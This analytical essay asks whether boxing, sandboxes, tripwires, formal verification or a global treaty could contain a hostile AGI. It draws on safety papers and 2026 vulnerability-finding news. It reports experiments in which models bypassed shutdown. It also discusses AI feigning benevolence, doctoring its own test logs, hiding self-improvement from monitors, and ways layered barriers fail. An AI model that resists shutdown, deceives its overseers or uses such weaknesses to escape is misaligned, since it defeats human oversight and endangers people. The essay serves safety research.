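# Can security precautions contain a hostile AGI, and would a global restriction on building one last?

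## What is the argument against relying on containment and restriction?

In AI safety, containment, also called boxing or confinement, means letting an AI system affect the world only through channels its keepers allow. Restriction means preventing anyone from building AI above some level of capability, by law, treaty, monitoring or force. Both are meant to protect people from a dangerous AI without anyone having to work out how to make the AI itself safe. Since at least 2010, some researchers have argued that neither can be relied on, and that the only dependable protection is an AI that has good aims to begin with.

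Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. People dispute where the line falls. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it from 0% to 100% with the kind of cognitive tests people take. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test.

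In the argument about containment, "superintelligence" has its older meaning of an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found departments mixing the old and new terms on a single web page.

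The argument also needs to explain how AGI would lead to superintelligence, because people have long experience of confining minds about as intelligent as their own but none of confining more intelligent ones. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave two reasons to expect a short interval between the two. First, cheap computing power might accumulate before anyone found the right software, so the first human-level AI could immediately run as an enormous number of copies, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. Second, an AI as skilled as people at designing AI could improve itself, with each version better at making the next. Precautions that suited the system when it was switched on might soon have to contain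 a much more intelligent one.

### Why a hostile AI need not be malicious

An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose aims conflict with human survival or welfare, even if it bears nobody any ill will. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) for the Singularity Institute, as Muehlhauser's organisation was then called. They dismissed as science fiction the idea that robots would rebel because they resented their low status. They worried instead about scarcity, because a superintelligence might have other uses for the energy and materials people need to stay alive.

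*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the reasoning in two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones developers will produce, though Bostrom thought the pi-calculator would probably be easier to build than a machine that values human welfare.

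Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own existence, because it can't act on the goal once somebody switches it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced his own 2008 version of the argument to the example of a chess robot, which can't play chess while it is off and so should try to stay on.

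An agent also has reason to acquire resources, and giving it a modest goal offers less protection than one might expect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. Its reason to preserve its goals matters most to anyone planning to contain it, because that gives it reason to resist correction as well as shutdown. The same reason can lead it to behave well for a time. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because being destroyed would end its work. If so, good behavior in containment is poor evidence of how it would behave outside.

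Philosophers have since questioned the step from "this would be useful" to "the agent will do it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, so to argue from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, one has to show that an AI would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

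Thorstad makes the same complaint about the best-known mathematical result in the area, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Their model treats shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, while other states lead to further options. They then shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each choice is best. In the simplest case, an agent can end up in one of four states with different rewards, and shutdown is one of them, so it is best in only a quarter of the shuffles. Roughly, the general theorem is that moves that keep more options open are optimal under at least as many shuffles as moves that close them off. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same count, most agents would now enter the network and stay. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or counting shuffles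 reveals little about what a real agent would do.

Self-preservation in particular has weaker support than its fame suggests. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards protecting those desires and towards choices that leave them more options later, but he would not give better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates what an idealised agent would prefer from what a trained system would do, a distinction that much of the older literature overlooks. An idealised agent favours continuing when it values a plan that keeps it running more than one that accepts interruption. Whether a trained system resists shutdown depends on the behaviour it has learned and the actions open to it.

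Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have had mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most thorough of them, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared once they told the models exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from models trying to finish the assigned task under unclear instructions. The models are now old and the stakes were low,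 so the results are rather weak evidence about how a far more capable system with settled aims of its own would behave.

These objections bear on how often an AI will turn out hostile. They leave the argument about containment mostly unaffected, because that argument assumes the AI is hostile and concerns whether containment would hold. A sceptic about instrumental convergence has reason to expect that containment will rarely be tested, but not that it is any more secure.

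### Containment, restriction and alignment

Containing one AI and stopping everybody from building one are separate tasks, though discussions of "controlling AI" often conflate them. Even if a laboratory contained its own system perfectly, it could have no influence on what other laboratories build. A treaty that ended all new development could still leave an existing system running uncontained.

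Containment has to hold against the AI, while restriction has to hold against people, chiefly companies and governments that want what the rules forbid. The point about superhuman intelligence therefore counts only against containment, because a treaty can collapse without an AI outwitting anyone. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, divide containment into keeping the system from interacting with the world and keeping it from persuading its keeper to let it out.

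Alignment, which means making an AI want what its makers or humanity want, is a third approach. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to find, among all the minds one could build, one that prefers to be friendly, rather than add a conscience to restrain an AI against its own preferences. They used the name "Friendly AI" for a system whose benevolent motives stay the same as it improves itself. To illustrate the stability they hoped for, they gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. The tendency to protect one's goals, which is alarming in an unfriendly AI, would then help humanity.

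### The argument and its five claims

Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave one paragraph of a seven-page article to the question of why people can't simply keep a dangerous AI off the internet. They argued first that confinement would "pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence", and that people should not be confident of winning. Second, even perfect confinement of one system might only delay the danger. The team that built it would probably have rivals close behind, some of them less careful, and governments racing for a national advantage might reward speed over safety.

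A global ban on building AGI is the natural remedy for careless rivals, but Yudkowsky and colleagues thought in 2010 that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce. Advanced AI would bring benefits, such as curing diseases, and would also confer a competitive edge. They were responding to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had suggested global restriction of dangerous technologies in 2000.

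The paper makes this claim in a single sentence and cites no historical cases, and "hard to enforce" is much weaker than "bound to fail". The paper also suggests that AI was probably mainly a software problem awaiting new insight. If a few clever people with ordinary computers could produce AGI, inspectors would have almost nothing to look for. But the frontier systems of 2026 are built in very large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier for inspectors to find. Proposals for restriction have multiplied as a result, and late in 2026, Giella reports, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence outright.

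Put together and stated at full strength, the argument comes to five claims:

1. Technical barriers fail. An AI smarter than the people who built its enclosure will find a way through that they did not foresee.
2. People open them. Even a sound enclosure has a gatekeeper, someone with the power to release the AI or to act on what it says, and the AI can work on that person.
3. One developer's success does not bind others. A contained AI in one place leaves everyone else free to build another and contain it badly, or not at all.
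4. A global restriction decays. The rewards for breaking it are large, and enforcement has to succeed everywhere for as long as the danger lasts.
5. So people can rely only on a well-motivated AI.

The first four claims rule out two routes to safety: a lasting restriction, and containment by every developer who reaches the dangerous level. Only claim 4 counts against restriction, but any one of claims 1 to 3 is enough to rule out containment. Someone defending containment alone therefore has to answer three claims, while a defender of restriction has to answer one, though it may be the hardest of the four.

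The fifth claim does not follow from the others. Showing that two protections are unreliable does not make a third one reliable, and if nobody can align a superintelligence, the correct conclusion from claims 1 to 4 is that people have no protection they can rely on. The argument needs a further premise, that alignment is achievable before somebody builds the dangerous system. Muehlhauser and Bostrom said only that giving an AI humane values is a challenging problem and that "it may be possible". Some of the best support for the premise comes from a critic, Thorstad, who argues that language models already grasp moral considerations well enough to avoid the crude misreadings of a goal found in the older literature. If that understanding governs what they do, alignment looks more tractable than it did in 2014. The orthogonality thesis is a reason for caution, since a system may understand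 human morality perfectly and still pursue a different goal.

Claim 3 is also a problem for alignment. One company's well-motivated AI does not stop a second company from building a badly motivated one. To recommend alignment over containment on these grounds, one has to assume either that every developer will adopt it or that the first friendly superintelligence would be strong enough to protect people from later, unfriendly ones. The five claims do not include either assumption.

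In 2026, AI agents well short of superintelligence got past barriers that were supposed to hold them. That is a reason to distrust such barriers as the only safeguard, but hardly a reason to do without them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom allowed that confinement may be useful as "an extra precaution" while safe AI is under development, and they put the search for safe confinement methods first on their list of technical research questions. Development is also when the makers know least about their system's goals and when, if all goes to plan, the system is still weak enough for confinement to make a difference.

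## Could a sealed computer hold a system smarter than its builders?

The first of the five claims concerns the few kinds of technical barriers that engineers would use to enclose an AI. A sandbox isolates a program from other systems in software, while an air gap isolates a computer physically, leaving it with no link to any outside network. A computer that sends nothing out is useless, so its operators also need channels to the outside, which they can keep few and narrow. Tripwires monitor the system and shut it down at signs of trouble. Engineers can also layer these barriers, so that an AI that gets past one still faces the next.

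Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, worked out what such an enclosure would have to guarantee. They considered a team that has built a capable system and wants to find out safely what it can do and what its goals are. But they wrote that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". Their example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. To that AI, a bug in the game is part of the world like anything else, so it uses any bug that raises the score. If a bug gave it access to the machine running the game, it might look for weaknesses there for the same reason, breaking out of its enclosure without any concept of escape.

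They asked for six guarantees:

1. The AI has no channel to or from the outside that its developers don't know about.
2. It can't alter logs or debugging information, so developers who inspect it see the computation it really performed.
3. The tripwires work reliably, and the AI can neither remove them nor examine them in detail.
4. Developers can repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same behaviour.
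5. After a test, they can return the hardware to its original state.
6. Tests running at the same time can't pass information to one another.

An air gap helps with the first of these but does nothing to protect the test results or the hardware. An AI that could doctor its own results might not need to break out, because its developers would conclude that it was safe and release it themselves. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues believed a team could build a container that did, mostly from existing techniques.

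*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) examines tripwires in more detail. A technical tripwire reacts to what the software does, such as changing its own code. A semantic tripwire reacts to what the AI is thinking, such as a plan to deceive its developers. It could catch trouble earlier, but only if the developers can read the system's plans. Either kind can fail if it raises too many false alarms, because people may ignore or disable it.

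The 2017 paper also sorts containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment uses convenient tools such as sandboxes and firewalls. Medium containment slows the work but keeps its cost within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment aims at theoretical assurance against a superintelligence, for instance by allowing the AI only a few yes/no answers, which makes the system far less useful. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to refuse heavy containment because anyone who adopted it would fall behind, and they thought light containment was unlikely to hold a superintelligence. Measures strong enough for the worst case may therefore go unused. Like Muehlhauser and Bostrom, they wanted containment as an aid during development, not as a long-term solution.

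### The reactor as a model

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, based his containment design on nuclear power. Reactor operators keep the chain reaction at a steady level rather than letting a nuclear explosion start and then trying to hold it inside concrete. In Turchin's design, the keepers' main task is likewise to stop the AI from improving itself beyond what the enclosure can contain.

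Turchin's scheme has four levels of defence. The innermost is a design that limits itself, as low-enriched fuel limits a power reactor, whose core would deform before a large nuclear explosion could develop. The second is a set of monitors that shut the system down when it turns against its keepers, like the emergency rods that drop into a reactor's core. Turchin argued that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision itself might be visible, though perhaps for only a millisecond and only if people can read the system's thoughts, which he conceded they can't do with most neural networks. The third level is the box itself. The fourth is a set of last-ditch measures against an AI that has already escaped, like the exclusion zone around a nuclear plant. Turchin noted that the comparison fails here, because radioactive contamination weakens with distance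 while an escaped AI would gain resources.

Turchin put the box's chance of stopping a malevolent AI at roughly 10%. He had more faith in limiting how often people use the AI, because every use, such as one answered question, carries some chance of catastrophe. If that chance is one in 10,000 and people ask only 1,000 questions, they have about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Turchin therefore advised using full AGI as seldom as possible and turning tasks into ones that a narrower program can do. For example, instead of consulting an AGI about drugs for years, people could ask it once for the code of a narrow AI that searches for drugs.

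The arithmetic is right, but a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is still dreadful. The drug-searching program would also come from a system nobody trusts, so somebody would have to check it. Rationing the AGI's use also conflicts with the commercial reason for building it, which is to use it all the time. Turchin expected that with millions of AIs running for many years, any containment system would eventually fail.

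### Why one hole can be enough

The case for expecting containment to fail is that, as in computer security generally, the defender has to close every hole, while the attacker needs to find only one. The standard answer is to add layers of protection, which works extremely well in theory. Suppose an enclosure has three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, meaning that one barrier's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. All three would then fail together once in a million attempts (100 × 100 × 100).

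But a fast AI might make a million attempts. The chance that every one fails is (1 − 1/1,000,000) raised to the millionth power, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one breach.

The assumption that the barriers fail independently is more fragile. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw common to all three, perhaps because they run on the same processor, then 10,000 attempts are enough for the same 63% chance of a breach. Improving the separate barriers would hardly help. If each became ten times as reliable, the chance of three unrelated failures would drop to one in a billion, but the overall risk per attempt would stay at about one in 10,000. The Fukushima plant had backup generators in case it lost outside power, but in 2011 a single tsunami flooded most of them.

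Babcock and colleagues recommended combining barriers of different types, since two sandboxes of the same type tend to have the same weaknesses. But Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby warn in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) that barriers designed separately leave uncontrolled gaps between them. A single team that designs all the barriers together can close those gaps but is more likely to repeat the same mistake in each one.

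Turchin's own estimate shows how multiplying failure rates can make a set of weak safety measures look much stronger than it is. He supposed that about 30 measures each fail nine times in ten, and found that they all fail together only about 4% of the time. He also reported an objection, which he credited to Yudkowsky, that an agent with enough ability would get through every stage. If an AI gets past the first barrier, its keepers have learned that it is very capable, and they should have less confidence in the remaining 29.

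The keepers have an advantage too, because an AI inside several layers has to avoid setting off even one alarm. In the common-flaw example, suppose each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a permanent shutdown. The AI would then get ten attempts on average, and its chance of finding the flaw before an alarm stops it would be roughly one in 1,000, however long the keepers had meant to run it. In this example, a mediocre alarm reduces the risk far more than three better walls do. The benefit depends on the keepers leaving the system off. If they restart it after every alarm, a thousand restarts bring the risk back to 63%.

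All these calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails by chance. A very intelligent attacker might study the enclosure, find the flaw by reasoning, and make a single attempt that triggers no alarm. The numbers are a fair guide to the danger from an AI that tries things at random, but they probably understate the danger from one that understands the machine better than its designers do.

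### Finding flaws and fixing them in 2026

One reply is that the number of flaws is finite and each repair removes one for good, so a patient defender should eventually fix them all. In 2026, AI provided a rough test of this by searching the world's software for flaws far more thoroughly than people had.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year. A separate tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Part of the longer-term growth comes from a change in reporting, as more organisations are now allowed to register flaws, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

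Microsoft's figures are easier to interpret because they cover only one company's products. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed nearly 1,100 more in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many.

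In some places, flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of the results. By 2 November the ledger held 37,966 findings and listed 217 of them as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over the preceding eight weeks, the ledger had added almost 12,000 findings and listed 15 more as fixed.

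That comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings were still unchecked candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had over 29,000 candidates in October and that people had reviewed about 6,000. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a fairer count. By the end of November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects and had confirmed patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Some reports waste maintainers' time. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports it received from Anthropic's new scanning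 service and accepted six as minor, while nine were still pending.

Attackers have gained less than one might have feared. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws exploited is still about 1.4%, although the number exploited has doubled along with the total. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a much narrower count by Google's threat researchers, who found 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Most of the increase came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that the vendor had already announced and patched. The keepers of a contained AI can protect against such attacks more easily than an ordinary company can, because they can switch the machine off until they have installed the patch.

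Most of the year's 100,000 flaws have nothing to do with sandboxes, so the total doesn't measure how secure any particular enclosure is. It is better evidence that the number of flaws a defender finds depends on the defender's skill at searching, though the supply may be finite. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on one academic test of finding software flaws rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, and thousands of flaws that years of human inspection had missed then came to light. This fits a 2017 warning from Babcock and colleagues, who found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix every flaw that was easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to think the result would withstand something smarter.

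Operators should use AI to search the sealed computer for security flaws. But the best AI they trust to do this will usually be weaker than the new system they want to contain, and if they ask the new system to do the search, they are relying on its honesty.

Software has a finite number of flaws, and a better way to take advantage of that is to use less software. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that looked for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake commented that reducing what an attacker can reach is the one thing that reliably works. The software enclosing a single AI could be tiny compared with Windows. But advanced AI runs on large clusters of graphics processors, and Babcock and colleagues singled out the drivers for these chips as a serious risk because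 they are very complicated and need deep access to the machine.

### What a proof covers

If testing can't show that an enclosure has no flaws, perhaps a mathematical proof can. In formal verification, programmers write an exact specification of what a piece of software must do, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, with another program checking each step. This is attractive for containment because, however good a clever attacker is at finding mistakes, it can't find one that doesn't exist.

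People have done this for real software. In 2009 a group in Australia finished a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others may do). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, compared with tens of millions of lines in a full commercial operating system, and the proof still took years.

Turchin doubted that proofs could settle the matter. He wrote that one would have to prove that the proof was correct, then prove that the second proof was correct, and so on without end. He also thought it impossible to prove anything about the behaviour of a superior intelligence.

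The first worry is overstated, because the program that checks a proof can be short enough for many experts to inspect, which gives good grounds for confidence without certainty. The second misses what containment needs. A theorem about the enclosure holds for any program inside it, so nobody has to predict what the AI will do. (Predicting what an arbitrary program will do runs into a limit from computability theory, which is a separate matter.)

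The more serious difficulty is that a proof covers only what its model of the machine includes. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as described and that the compiler translated the code correctly for the processor. Babcock and colleagues describe a case where such an assumption failed. Some programming languages guarantee that a program can't touch memory that doesn't belong to it, but researchers had corrupted memory from inside one of them because the chips did not behave as the guarantee required.

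Engineers can add more of the hardware to the model, and each addition removes a known kind of mismatch. But they can't model what they don't know about the machine, and an AI that understood physics and chip design better than they do would have an advantage there. A proof can establish that everything the AI sends out goes through the permitted channel, but not that a person who reads the messages will act wisely.

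Even with these gaps, verification rules out the ordinary programming errors that an attacker could otherwise search for in millions of lines of code. The attacker has to find a mistake in the specification or a physical effect that the model left out. Both are probably much rarer than programming errors, though nobody can say how much rarer they would be for a superintelligence.

### Physics and a head start

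However intelligent a system is, it can't break the laws of physics or send a signal where there is no path. It also can't send more through a narrow channel than the channel can carry. Ten yes/no answers can form only 2^10 = 1,024 different messages. A thousand carry 125 bytes, about one sentence of plain text, which is very little room for a computer program or an elaborate argument. The limit applies across a series of runs only if the AI can't continue from where the last run ended, which is one reason the fifth guarantee, a clean reset, matters.

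A sealed computer protects people only if its keepers know every path out of it. Real computers give off radio signals as they work, and Babcock and colleagues point out that shielding against this is mainly a military technology. Staff also make connections they shouldn't to get around technical problems. So physics does restrain the AI, but the limits depend on the actual machine and building, which may differ from the plans.

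The more tightly an AI is isolated, the less useful it is. Turchin thought a very effectively isolated system would be useful only for abstract mathematics. That trade-off may be better than it sounds, because people can check a proof without trusting the system that produced it. But most of what companies want from AGI, such as running a business or treating patients, can't be checked that way.

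The remaining reply is that a large enough starting advantage beats greater skill. In chess, a weaker player will beat a stronger one who gives large enough odds by starting without some pieces. The keepers of a contained AI have a large starting advantage because they choose its hardware and can pause it, copy it, examine its memory or erase it. Babcock and colleagues add that the keepers control everything the AI learns from, so they can keep secrets from it more easily than an ordinary company can keep them from a hacker. Turchin notes that an AI trying to make itself more capable inside the box would also have to hide the change from its observers, and that the most effective ways of improving itself are the most conspicuous.

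Developers have already given up part of this advantage. The 2017 guidelines recommend keeping books on psychology, negotiation and computer security from a contained AI, along with manuals for its own software and hardware. Companies now train their models on enormous collections of public text, which contain all of these. Withholding such material was always in tension with teaching an AI what people value, because the AI has to learn a lot about people to do that, and the same knowledge helps it manipulate them.

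Nobody knows how much intelligence a given head start can offset. Turchin guessed that an AI equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and containable, and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most defences. He called the lower figure an intuitive bet. Experience with current systems is of limited help, since an enclosure can hold simply because the system inside isn't trying to leave. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model showed less tendency to escape in controlled tests while getting better at finding flaws. The reduced tendency to escape reflects the model's inclinations, so only its improved ability to find flaws bears on whether the enclosure would hold if those inclinations changed.

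## Does computability theory prove that containment is impossible?

A mathematical proof that no enclosure could hold a superintelligence would matter a great deal, because estimates of how well one would hold are largely guesswork. The theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is correct, but it is narrower than the title suggests. The paper argues that "total containment is, in principle, impossible" because of limits on what any computer can work out.

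### The halting problem

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. This simple machine can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, given enough time. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it, much as a laptop can run any program.

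Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure's answer about that program would be wrong in both cases. Running a program and watching it doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day.

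### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy therefore needs a test, Harm(R, D), which decides whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. The proof that no such test works for every program has five steps:

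1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something that harms humans.
3. If T halts on I, the program goes on to its second part and harms people. If T never halts, the program never gets that far. So it harms people exactly when T halts.
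4. Apply Harm to this program. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm does not exist.

The paper extends its argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that the world can present it with any input such a machine could take, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. Deciding whether the machine is safe would then require deciding whether arbitrary programs are safe.

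Little of the mathematics was new. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can sort all programs into the two groups. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice too, and also conclude that no general test could determine whether a machine is superintelligent.

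### What the theorem leaves open

A test for harm can err by clearing a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. The theorem shows that no test avoids both mistakes for all programs, but a test can easily avoid the first by refusing everything. The practical question is how many useful programs a cautious test can still let through.

Engineers already use tests of this kind. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of eBPF, which adds small programs to an operating system's kernel. Its checker admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions and conclude that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful, which does not show that containment will fail.

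The theorem also leaves open whether someone can prove a particular program safe. As CSER points out, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. One of the paper's own examples, the busy beaver, has since illustrated this. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, confirming that a machine two researchers had found in 1989 was the five-state busy beaver. The general problem remains unsolvable, and particular cases can still be hard, since this one took 35 years to settle.

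Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that proofs about programs work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A machine that could help with epidemics or poverty, they argued, would have to run unrestricted programs and take the whole world as input. CSER answers that being able to run any program doesn't mean running arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, yet people choose their calculations for reasons. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines.

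CSER is right about the logic, but the restriction would make AI agents much less useful, because writing and running new programs is much of what people want them for. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees. A large neural network is one particular program, so the theorem doesn't rule out a proof that it is safe, but people don't understand the network well enough to write one.

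Finally, many barriers work without predicting what a program will do. An air gap works the same way whatever the computer behind it is calculating. In the proof, the dangerous program can perform a harmful operation once T halts. If the enclosure blocks that operation, the program does no harm whether or not T halts. A monitor that intercepts forbidden operations as they occur doesn't need to predict them either, but it has to recognise them. It is straightforward to recognise an attempt to open a network connection, and very hard to recognise a message that will persuade an engineer to do something foolish a week later. The difficulty of predicting harm therefore matters most for the AI's permitted output, because someone has to judge the consequences before letting it through.

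### Finite computers

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. A deterministic program with m bits of memory, including whatever records its place in the program, can be in at most 2^m states. After that many steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat forever. An observer who waits long enough can therefore always find out what the program will do, provided nothing outside affects it.

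However, the wait can be absurdly long. A program with only 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that there is no general shortcut, since a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs with m bits of memory, and its own memory can't be much smaller than m bits if m is large.

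His result about time limits is more encouraging for containment than it sounds, because it supports blocking forbidden operations rather than trying to predict them. Suppose the keepers let a program run for at most T steps and want to know in advance whether it will do something forbidden in that time. Any test that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would. In the worst case, prediction is therefore no faster than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation if it comes up.

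In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) want developers to build AI from parts they have already proved safe, and to guarantee that it halts. One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations. If the input has L bits, people could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. Filtering the outputs takes far less computation. A second program checks each output as it appears and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

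Agents complicate this because they run a network repeatedly, and nothing guarantees that the loop will end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop. The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but halting only makes the question answerable. The filter works only as well as its judge, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The judge would have to recognise harmful outputs from a system that may understand the consequences better than the judge does, and detect when a series of individually harmless outputs adds up to something dangerous.

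### The theorems of 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly made the limits more precise. Pérez-Acle shows that anyone watching a program will eventually see it do something forbidden if it ever does, but no amount of watching can confirm that every safe program is safe. His example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when he wrote in November 2026.

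He also tested 2.2 million random programs, each with 4 to 24 instructions, to measure how often undecidability arises by chance. It is rare in random programs, although it is certain in programs written to defeat the checker. Only 1.6% of the programs he could classify were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while watching for 128 steps missed none of any length.

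A hostile AI might well write such programs, but they are dangerous only if the checker must always give a verdict or gives one too quickly. For any checker that never clears a harmful program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for proof that the checker has cleared it and does the forbidden thing if it finds any. The checker can never clear this program, so the program never acts and is in fact safe. The keepers lose only the use of one harmless program.

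Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related result about AI reviewers that may answer "don't know". They call a reviewer accurate if it is never wrong when it answers. They construct a program that people can easily prove well-behaved if they assume the reviewer is accurate, but that an accurate reviewer can never approve. So if a reviewer is accurate and people trust it to be, it must fall short of human reasoning somewhere. Here too, the error is an unnecessary refusal. Keepers who use one AI to check another should worry much more about whether the reviewer is accurate, which the theorem assumes.

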